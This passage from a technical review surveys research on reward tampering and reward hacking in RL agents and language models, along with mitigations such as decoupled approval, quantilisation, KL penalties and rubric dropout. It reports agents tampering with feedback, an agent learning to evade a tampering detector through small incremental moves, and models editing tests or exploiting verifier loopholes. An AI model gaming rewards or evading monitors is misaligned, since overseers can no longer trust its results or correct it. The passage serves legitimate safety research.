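The main experiment took place in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks represents the current score. The agent can push or carry the blocks, which changes the feedback it receives. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

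| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained directly on true rewards had no incentive to tamper, so its 6 percent tampering rate was presumably accidental. The decoupled policy-gradient agent had the same rate.

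Using approval produced most of the policy-gradient agents' gain in true reward. The approval agent without decoupling already earned 13.4, and decoupling added only 0.3, which could be due to variation between runs. Decoupling did clearly reduce tampering, from 18 to 6 percent. Without it, the approval agents mostly gathered apples but tampered when they came across the blocks.

Trusted information can fail if the agent has an incentive to get around it, as happened with the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained the detector on labelled examples of tampering, penalized the agent when it fired, and ended the episode if its confidence was high. It caught a separately trained standard agent in 98 percent of episodes. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46 percent of episodes.

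The experiment provides almost no evidence about sample efficiency. All the measurements describe behaviour after convergence, so they don't show how much data each method needs to converge. Uesato and colleagues ran most agents for eight hours, or about 100 million steps, and averaged two runs per agent. They ran the standard agents for 24 hours, and those agents' tampering rates still varied by 20 percent across three runs. They also list high sample complexity as a limitation.

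The approval scores came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had first trained on the true rewards of the same task, so an agent that could already do the task was available to advise the new one at every step. A person giving one score per second would need about 28,000 hours to supply 100 million scores. Uesato and colleagues point out that other approval-based methods learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. This suggests that approval can require far less human feedback, but it is unclear whether the same is true of decoupled approval.

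### Cancelled corruption still adds noise

The proof concerns the average update. Individual updates still contain the corruption, which a learner has to average out. The following calculation is an inference from the proof, and Uesato and colleagues do not report it.

Suppose the agent works or tampers with equal probability, and increasing a parameter z makes tampering more likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is +0.5 for a query about tampering and −0.5 for a query about working. With clean approval, half the updates to z are −0.5 and half are 0. Their average is −0.25, which discourages tampering, and their variance is 0.0625.

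When tampering adds 10 to half the scores, the four equally likely updates are −0.5, 0, −5.5 and +5. Their average is still −0.25, but their variance is about 13.8, or 221 times the variance without tampering. The agent has to average about 600 updates, instead of about three, to get the direction right about 95 percent of the time.

Subtracting the average score as a baseline lowers the figure to about 270. It cannot remove the rest, because the baseline does not account for whether the agent has just tampered. Subtraction would fully remove a corruption that was the same at every step.

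Decoupling turns a systematic error into a random one, so the learner needs more samples. The extra noise grows roughly with the square of the ratio of the corruption to the true difference between the actions. If tampering added 100 instead of 10, the agent would need about 100 times as many updates. Corruptions can be this large. In the apple-gathering task, the standard agents' returns were on a scale roughly 300 times the normal one. But the decoupled agents in the small world usually learned despite a corruption of 10, so this noise need not prevent learning.

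### Using a correct verifier on some steps

With language models, researchers can mix trusted feedback into ordinary training more directly. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty arithmetic checkers and a correct one, which they call the oracle. For faults that had caused a plateau, using the oracle on every tenth step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For a fault that had caused collapse, sparse use only slowed the collapse slightly, but using the oracle on every second step prevented it.

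The difference follows roughly from the earlier calculation about triggers. If the oracle scores a share f of the steps, outputs containing a harmful trigger such as "python" get a reward of 0 on those steps and 1 on the others, an average of 1 − f. Honest answers earn more only when their accuracy exceeds 1 − f. With the oracle on every tenth step, that requires more than 90 percent accuracy, and a model that starts at 20 percent produces the trigger long before it reaches that level. With the oracle on every second step, the threshold is 50 percent, the same as for a faulty verifier that accepts the trigger only half the time, which the models did not exploit.

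The oracle can still teach a model whose accuracy has reached a plateau, but it has little to reinforce once a model has collapsed. If all problems were equally hard, a model that had collapsed to an accuracy of 0.6 percent would produce a correct answer in only about 2 percent of groups of four rollouts. The oracle would reject every answer in the other groups, so every advantage in them would be zero. A model stuck at 64 percent under the "Certainly" fault would produce both correct and wrong answers in about 81 percent of groups.

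In most cases, alternating did not remove the trigger. The models learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the faulty verifier eventually accepted everything they wrote. From then on, the models learned only from the oracle's steps. It is therefore unclear whether the faulty steps were worth running. The natural comparison would be a run of 50 oracle steps alone, which would use the same amount of trusted feedback as 500 steps with the oracle on every tenth, but a tenth of the compute.

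### Choosing which labels to buy

Sometimes no verifier is available because nobody knows the correct answers. A model can then train on pseudo-labels, answers it generates itself, commonly by taking the majority answer among its rollouts. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within roughly 260 steps, while the reward the model received kept rising.

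*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines pseudo-labels with a small number of correct labels bought for selected problems. Gupta and Joshi report that buying labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose the problems, but not when they were chosen at random.

The choice of which problems to label seems to matter because a correct label changes nothing if the pseudo-label was already right. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on about 26 percent of the problems in MATH-500. Labelling a random 20 percent of the problems would correct a fifth of those errors and leave about 21 percent of the labels wrong. Using the same number of labels only on problems where the majority answer was wrong would leave about 6 percent wrong.

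On AIME 2024, a harder set of competition problems, the majority answer was wrong 73 percent of the time. Labelling 20 percent of the problems at random would leave 59 percent wrong, and perfect targeting would leave 53 percent. Targeting helps most when the budget is large enough to cover most of the errors. Here the budget is far too small for that, and almost any label is useful because the model is usually wrong.

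Perfect targeting is impossible because it would require knowing which pseudo-labels are wrong before buying the correct ones. Wang and colleagues' selection method, CARE, has to estimate which ones are wrong. An error that the model makes confidently and consistently is likely to be the hardest to find this way, because a unanimous wrong answer looks like a reliable one.

### Proof checks in place of human labels

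*JURY-RL* (2026) describes a method that needs no human labels. It takes the most common answer among the model's rollouts and tries to verify it with a formal proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If the proof succeeds, the method rewards only the rollouts that gave this answer. If the check is inconclusive, it discards the answer and assigns substitute rewards that average zero.

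Gupta and Joshi report results close to those of training on correct answers for all three models tested. One model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on correct answers.

This performance is more surprising because the proof checks are not fully trustworthy. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement faithfully translates the original problem. Gupta and Joshi put the precision of the whole procedure at 84.5 percent, so about one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong. They also cite a method that gives extra weight in the vote to answers confirmed by a software tool. The tool's precision was only 25 to 39 percent, yet the method beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers that the tool failed to confirm made results worse.

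So an external check can help without being perfect. It probably matters more that its errors differ from the model's own, although a policy might eventually learn to exploit mistakes in translation as it would any other false positive.

### The price of a label

Comparing methods by the number of labels they use can be misleading, because one label can cover more training in one method than in another. A correct answer to a problem can be used to score every rollout for that problem, including those in later passes through the data. An expert's grade covers only the output the expert read, and an approval score covers one query in one state.

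A full run in Egashira and colleagues' experiments included 32,000 problems and 128,000 rollouts. The table applies the different shares of trusted feedback to a run of that size. The prices are assumptions, chosen only to show how much they matter.

| Trusted feedback | Number of items | Assumed price per item | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof attempt for every problem | 32,000 | $0.05 | $1,600 |
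| Correct answers, every tenth step | 3,200 | $2 | $6,400 |
| Correct answers for 20% of problems | 6,400 | $2 | $12,800 |
| Expert grades for each output, every tenth step | 12,800 | $2 | $25,600 |
| Correct answers, every second step | 16,000 | $2 | $32,000 |
| Expert grades for each output, every second step | 64,000 | $2 | $128,000 |

At these prices, the proof attempts are the cheapest option, even though they outnumber the correct answers in the second row ten to one. They remain cheaper than labelling 20 percent of the problems as long as an attempt costs less than a fifth as much as a label. Labelling would be cheaper for problems that an expert can answer in seconds but that are hard to formalize.

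The shares come from different tasks and faults, so they may not apply to a new task or fault. Every second step means five times as much feedback as every tenth, and a designer doesn't know which to plan for without knowing whether a fault will cause a plateau or a collapse.

Trusted effort can also go into improving the verifier instead of judging outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60, or 40 cents per repaired task. A repaired test suite scores every later rollout at no extra charge, whereas an expert has to be paid for each new output.

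## The view that optimization should be limited

A designer who has no trusted labels and cannot repair the verifier can still limit how hard the agent optimizes its reward. Shortcut policies often have the highest observed rewards, so an agent that settles for a good score may avoid them. This approach requires no new kind of data, but it can reduce performance because the agent may also pass up the best policies that take no shortcuts.

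### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues study quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. A quantilising agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random one of the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ and stays there.

Suppose that at most q of n states are corrupt and that the environment is easy in the sense described earlier. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states then have a true reward of δ or more. In the worst case, all q corrupt states are on the list and are worth nothing. The agent's expected true reward per round is still at least

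δ × [1 − q ÷ ((1 − δ) × n)]

Raising δ excludes mediocre states but shortens the list, so corrupt states take up a larger share of it. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which gives

regret per round ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

With 1 corrupt state in 100, √(q/n) is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. The list has at least ten states, at most one of them corrupt, so the agent has at least a 90 percent chance of a reward of 0.9 or more. Its average reward is therefore at least 0.81, and its regret is at most 0.19 per round. With δ at 0.5, the bound on regret rises to 0.51, because the agent may choose a state with a reward of only 0.5. With δ at 0.99, the corrupt state could make up the whole list, and the bound guarantees nothing. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1 per round.

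When q/n is small, the bound is about 2√(q/n), so halving the bound requires reducing the number of corrupt states to a quarter. More rounds don't lower the bound, because the agent never leaves the state it picked.

If corruption inflates the readings, randomizing can help even when the corrupt states are placed at random, contrary to a remark by Everitt and colleagues. In the earlier example of 1,000 states, where corrupt states always read 1, an agent that picked at random from the 100 highest readings would end up in a corrupt state about one time in ten, instead of almost always.

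It also matters whether the agent randomizes over actions or states. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a sound state with a reward just below 1, and many other actions all lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that adds randomness to its actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent picks at random between the two states, so it chooses the sound one half the time.

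Language models pose the same difficulty. If the reward wrongly favors answers containing "Certainly", thousands of different wrong answers can exploit that fault, so a random pick from the top-scoring answers may still exploit it. Everitt and colleagues' general version avoids this by grouping policies by the states that supply their reward. But it has to evaluate every policy first, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

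### Quantilisation on a grid

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version on the 25-tile grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt tile. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax Q-learning picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
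| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The formula gives a recommended δ of 0.8 when one of 25 tiles is corrupt, but that setting performed worst of the three when there was one goal tile. The regret bound doesn't cover this grid, because the theorem applies only when high rewards are common, and at least 20 of the tiles are worth only 0.1.

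Even so, the threshold should have made no difference. Only the goal tiles and the corrupt tile show a reward above 0.2, so all three agents should choose among the same tiles and average about 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goal tiles. The results for two and four goal tiles roughly fit. With one goal tile, the agents with the two higher thresholds average too far below 0.45 for chance to explain over 100 runs, so the code may not have followed the definition.

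### Staying close to a reference model

The usual way to limit optimization in language models is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref:

KL = average, over the policy's outputs y, of log(π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x))

Training then maximizes the observed reward minus β × KL. If training could reach the exact optimum, the probability of each output would be proportional to

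π_ref(y | x) × e^(observed reward of y ÷ β)

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula, called exponential tilting, as an idealized form of training with the penalty.

The formula implies some protection when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly 20 percent of the time, uses a shortcut that the verifier accepts 1 percent of the time, and gives rejected answers the rest of the time. At β = 0.2, the weight of every accepted output grows by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148. The optimal policy is then correct 93 percent of the time and uses the shortcut 4.6 percent of the time. The shortcut's share stays below 5 percent however weak the penalty is, because correct answers remain 20 times as common as shortcuts.

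This protection disappears if the shortcut scores higher than a correct answer, as it can with a reward model that gives graded scores. If the shortcut earns 1.5 and a correct answer earns 1, the ratio of shortcuts to correct answers rises 12-fold at β = 0.2 and 148-fold at β = 0.1, where shortcuts outnumber correct answers seven to one.

The penalty also suppresses good answers that the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model solves a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 solves it only about 1.5 percent of the time, even with a perfect verifier and unlimited training. Random errors lower the final accuracy further, as the balance point in the two-answer model showed. The penalty slows training only slightly at first, because its gradient is zero at the reference model, but the slowdown grows as the policy moves away.

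### Overoptimized reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of what happens without such a limit. In place of human judges, a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies.

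They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell. Writing d for √KL, they fitted the gain in gold reward as

R = d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants a and b depend on the optimization method and the proxy, and b shrinks as the proxy gets larger. In the second formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. With best-of-n sampling, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

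In their experiments, a KL penalty did no better than stopping early. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, but the penalty raised the proxy's score at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and found that it also fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length, which models often exploit as a shortcut, did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

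Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. A designer should therefore raise K in step with log M. A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 11 percent, leaving aside a constant for how well comparisons carry over between prompts.

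To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of up to four billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With clean labels, √(log M) accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. The researchers optimized by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting sampled answers rather than by training a policy, so the rule for setting K is untested in reinforcement learning.

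### Knowing when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that is guaranteed to prevent such a decline. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They represent a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is a list of the same length, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the policy's expected reward. Geometrically, each reward function is a direction, and the policies fill a many-sided solid. They measure the error in the reward as the angle between the observed and true directions, after discarding any component that no policy can affect.

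During training, the policy starts inside the solid and moves in the direction of the observed reward. If the angle between the observed and true rewards is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and this change of direction can make the true reward fall.

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the observed reward, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true reward must rise as long as that sum is below 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. Because cos φ is the rate at which observed reward rises, relative to the fastest possible rate, the rule is to stop as soon as

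(gain in observed reward ÷ distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the observed reward's list)

Training stops when the observed reward's rate of increase falls to 17, 50 or 87 percent of the fastest possible rate when θ is 10, 30 or 60 degrees, respectively.

The designer needs a sound upper limit on θ, but doesn't need to know where the reward is wrong. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this limit from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expensive evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too high, training stops sooner than necessary. If it is too low, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as with unlimited optimization.

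They tested the rule on small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 percent of cases without the rule and never fell with it, but the rule reduced the true reward by an average of 10 to 44 percent, depending on the type and size of the environment. In the four-fifths of cases where the true reward would not have fallen anyway, stopping early could only reduce it. The losses were smaller when θ was small.

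### Hiding part of the scoring rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) limit how much a policy can gain from any one part of its reward. They study tasks without a single correct answer, such as giving medical advice, where a language-model judge checks each response against a list of criteria. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Some criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across many prompts, so a policy can use the same template to satisfy them each time.

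Rubric Dropout removes a random fraction f of the criteria at each training step and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all rollouts for a prompt on the same shortened list, which keeps their scores comparable. Evaluation uses the full list.

The method doesn't change which responses score best on average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies the expected advantage by 1 − f and adds noise, which is largest for responses that depend on one criterion. Suppose one response beats its group by 1 point on one criterion, and another beats it by 0.1 on each of ten. At f = 0.5, both have an expected advantage of 0.5, but the first gets either 0 or 1, while the second usually gets between 0.3 and 0.7. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout works, not as an established mechanism.

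They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions and tested them every 20 steps on separate benchmarks. Both the cheap judge used in training and a stronger gold judge that cost 20 times as much scored the responses. The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter model. Figures are percentages, averaged over steps 400 to 600 except for the peaks.

| Measure | Medical, no dropout | Medical, f ≈ 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, f ≈ 50% |
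| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak gold score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Gold score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria accepted only by the training judge | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Full-rubric reward on training prompts | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

The science result is stronger than the medical one. On the medical questions, Yang and colleagues ran one dropout setting twice with a four-billion-parameter model, scoring 26.2 and 23.1. The model without dropout scored 23.2, so only the first run showed a gain. They ran nearly all the other settings only once.

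Dropping more criteria doesn't always help. In the medical runs, dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave a gold score half a point lower than using no dropout. Dropping similar criteria together raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. If three criteria repeat one requirement, independent dropout at 50 percent removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a block removes them half the time.

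### Fewer shortcuts or slower learning

A method that slows all learning also delays the learning of shortcuts, so it can look robust when methods are compared after a fixed number of steps. Yang and colleagues check for this in the last row of their table. If dropout had only slowed training, the full-rubric reward on the training prompts should have been lower, but it was nearly the same.

The check is weak at this stage of training because rewards are near the maximum, where slower and faster runs look similar. Yang and colleagues extended the largest model's runs to two passes through the data, and the advantage of dropout persisted. They also compared runs at points where the training judge wrongly accepted the same share of criteria. When that share was 40 percent on the medical questions, the gold score was 31.3 with dropout and 28.5 without. Dropout therefore seems to do more than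 slow learning, but it doesn't prevent the gold score from falling. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without.

The same test can be applied to the other methods by asking whether they yield more true reward at the same observed reward:

- Quantilisation passes on the grid. With four goal tiles and δ = 0.8, its average observed reward was about the same as Q-learning's, at 0.92, and its true reward was over 80 times as high.
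- Softmax Q-learning gave up over a quarter of the observed reward there and still earned only 0.111 in true reward.
- The KL penalty fails in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since the proxy overrated the policy by more at every distance.
- Early stopping can't pass, because it follows the same path as ordinary training and only ends it sooner.

A method that fails the test can still be useful. Dropout is most useful to a designer who cannot tell when to stop training. In the science runs, ordinary training stopped at its peak would have scored 67.5, ten points more than the late average with dropout, but finding that peak requires a gold judge, which is a form of trusted feedback.

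### The cost when the reward was right

Critics can object that all these limits do the most harm where the observed reward was right. When the reward is accurate, a quantilising agent passes over the best state for a good one, and a KL penalty suppresses rare correct answers along with rare shortcuts. If a verifier's errors are random and J is above zero, optimizing harder is the right response. Karwowski and colleagues concede that their method can earn less true reward than unlimited optimization, and recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

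The usual reply is that accepting this loss insures against a larger one. In the example of 100 states, with true rewards spread evenly up to 1, the quantilising agent with δ = 0.9 loses about 0.05 per round if no state is corrupt. If one state is corrupt, the quantilising agent loses at most 0.19, while a maximizing agent that chooses a corrupt state with a true reward of 0 loses 1. On these figures, quantilisation is worthwhile if the chance of such a state is above about 6 percent. The loss without corruption is much larger where good states are scarce, and a designer may have no way to estimate the chance of corruption.

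A designer can also treat the limit as temporary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward before continuing training. Gao and colleagues calculate the possible benefit of splitting training into k equal stages and training a new reward model on fresh labels for each. Under simplifying assumptions, the final gold reward rises by b × d × log k. At the distance where a single stage would peak, two stages would give about 69 percent more gold reward than one. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

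## How soon agents learn the shortcut compared with the intended task

Stopping training early, the simplest limit on optimization, only helps if the agent learns the intended task before it learns the shortcut. The agent may learn the shortcut first, because a shortcut is usually simpler than the task and one trick may work on every problem. But it may instead learn the task first, because it can often do part of the task already and may almost never try the shortcut early in training.

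Researchers who study language models usually call shortcut behaviour reward hacking. They measure its onset as the training step at which the behaviour passes a stated threshold. Each study uses its own threshold, so step numbers from different studies are not directly comparable.

### Discovery and amplification

An agent learns a shortcut in two stages. During discovery, the agent has not yet produced the shortcut, so training cannot reinforce it. During amplification, the verifier rewards the shortcut and training makes it more frequent.

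In a run with 512 rollouts per step, an agent that uses the shortcut in 1 of 1,000 rollouts produces about 0.5 examples of it per step on average, so the first is expected within about 2 steps. If the agent uses it in 1 of 1,000,000 rollouts, the first is expected after about 2,000 steps.

Amplification depends much less on the starting frequency, at least in the simplest model. In replicator growth, an idea from evolutionary biology, a behaviour with share x of all rollouts gains

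s × x × (1 − x)

per step, where s reflects how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. If its share starts at x₀, it reaches one half after

log((1 − x₀) ÷ x₀) ÷ s steps

At s = 0.1, amplifying a shortcut takes 69 steps if it starts at 1 in 1,000 and 138 steps if it starts at 1 in 1,000,000. The rarer shortcut takes only twice as long to amplify, although it takes a thousand times as long to discover.

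GRPO may amplify rare behaviour more slowly than this. The two-answer equation for training with a clean reward also applies when the rewarded answer is a shortcut. In that equation, a rare answer is seldom sampled, so it gets few updates, which slows its relative growth.

| Starting frequency | First example due after | Replicator growth to 50%, s = 0.1 | Two-answer GRPO equation, growth to 50% |
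| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 step | 46 steps | 20/η |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 steps | 69 steps | 63/η |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,953 steps | 138 steps | 2,000/η |

By the GRPO equation, the shortcut that starts at 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 32 times as long to amplify as the one that starts at 1 in 1,000. Neither formula includes the possibility that reinforcing a shortcut on one problem makes it more frequent on others, which would amplify both shortcuts faster.

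Two runs with identical settings can also have very different onsets, because the time to discovery varies widely. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, about 5 percent of runs would produce an example in the first 100 steps, and 37 percent would still have none after 1,953 steps.

The shortcut's final share also depends on how often the model already solves the problem as intended. In replicator growth, two behaviours that earn the same reward keep the same ratio to each other. Suppose a model solves a problem as intended in 20 percent of attempts and uses the shortcut in 0.1 percent, and the verifier rewards both fully. Both replace wrong answers, and the shortcut ends with a share of about 0.5 percent. If the model solves the problem as intended only once in 100,000 attempts and still uses the shortcut in 0.1 percent, the shortcut ends with 99 percent. Under replicator growth, then, the shortcut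 becomes dominant on problems the model rarely solves as intended, and it affects other problems mainly by spreading to them.

### Onset in 325 coding runs

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs with more than 19 million rollouts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems from LeetCode, and deliberately left a loophole in the verifier. In most runs, a model could earn the full reward by supplying weak tests of its own. In 20 runs, it only had to pass the worked examples printed with the problem.

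Onset here is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole. A program that includes weak tests of its own counts as an exploit even if it also solves the problem, so accuracy may not have fallen by onset.

Deng and colleagues found that models that exploited the loophole more frequently before training often did not reach onset sooner, which implies that amplification does not work the same way everywhere. Some took much longer, and the same model reached onset at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts.

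One reason is that an overall rate combines behaviours that are not equally likely to become common. In the runs with visible examples, many early programs passed the examples but were simply wrong. Programs that memorized the examples were much rarer at first but eventually dominated. The problem also matters, because rewarding an exploit on one problem may barely affect the others, while rewarding it on another makes exploits more common throughout the training set.

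To predict onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that includes this spread. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct program, an exploit and any other output. At each step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities, computes advantages as GRPO does, and updates the probabilities for every problem using interactions estimated from real runs.

They fitted it to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the larger model's onset under eight training recipes. Its median prediction was off by 11.3 percent on average. Estimates from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5 percent on average, which shows how much onset varies by chance. Both averages are slightly low because both errors are exactly zero for one recipe, which has a lower learning rate. The errors are presumably zero because those runs never reached onset and the study records such runs at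 their final step. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

### More rollouts per problem

Agents began using the shortcut earlier with more than the usual 16 rollouts per problem. Deng and colleagues explain that more rollouts give a rare exploit more chances to appear.

GRPO's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of group size. If one rollout in a group of G earns the reward and the others earn nothing, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for 16 rollouts and 7.9 for 64. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts roughly doubles the expected update towards a very rare exploit at each step, after averaging over the group and accounting for the higher chance that the exploit appears.

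With groups four times as large, each step uses four times as many rollouts, so the push per rollout is only about half as strong. Larger groups can therefore make the shortcut appear after fewer steps but more rollouts. Onset is better measured in rollouts when the budget depends on them. The same arithmetic applies to learning a rare correct answer.

### The order of the problems

Training often starts with easy problems so that the model has some success early on. In Deng and colleagues' runs, the exploit emerged earlier with this order than with many of the alternatives. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. The replicator calculation is consistent with this explanation.

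They also used the simulator to screen hand-designed orders and tested the four most promising in real training. With these four, onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orders. Accuracy before onset, counting only correct programs without an exploit, was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

That is a small gain for nearly twice as many steps. Perhaps the models had learned most of what they could by the time the exploit normally took over. If so, an early onset does little harm if someone stops training in time. Or the new orders may have delayed learning of the intended task as well as the exploit. Only runs on the true reward could distinguish between these explanations.

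### Shortcuts that conflict with the task

The programming runs varied the training recipe but kept the loophole much the same. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied the shortcut instead. They trained Qwen3-4B on answers that a language-model judge scored against written criteria, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature. The judge's score without the bonus serves as the true reward, although the judge presumably has biases too.

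The study tested four features on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. It defined onset as the first step at which the bonus has created a large enough gap between the observed and clean rewards and enough of the high-scoring answers contain the feature. It tried 12 pairs of thresholds for these two conditions and used the most common result.

The odds ratio in the table is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one, over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. The last column gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for the same task.

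| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

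Within each task, shortcuts with lower odds ratios had later onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that features which accompany good answers become more common as the agent learns the task, while other features have to spread even though the task favors answers without them. The pattern is based on three shortcuts per task. The 60-step window also ends just before the first onset, so the ratios for the earliest shortcuts may already reflect some of their rise.

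The model never exploited the other two combinations, blessings in the instruction task and a fixed format in the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the model to find in the time available. If so, the model might have started exploiting them in a longer run.

In five of the six successful cases, the shortcut spread quickly, with its frequency rising by at least 40 percent in the 100 steps after onset. The sixth, the fixed format, took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers. When asked directly, the model could produce this format only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 didn't speed up its spread, although simple replicator growth would predict a speedup. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have cancelled part of the larger bonus.

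The shortcuts that appeared last did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on the health benchmark and 31.7 on the instruction benchmark, and training without any bonus raised these to 47.4 and 33.3. Both self-praise runs ended well below the untrained model. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that triggers which accompany poor answers tend to do more harm if they spread. Even if no shortcut appears in the first 400 steps, a later one may still do serious harm.

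### Shortcuts inherited from fine-tuning data

A model can also learn a shortcut before reinforcement learning starts. Developers often first fine-tune the model on example answers from a stronger one, and some of those answers may contain a shortcut.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can also edit the puzzle's definition and the test that checks its solution, so it can pass without solving the puzzle. The researchers can compute the true reward exactly, but used only the test result for training.

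Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to exploit the test. The researchers then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as a developer without access to the true reward might do. About 190 of these (1.2 percent) had passed by tampering.

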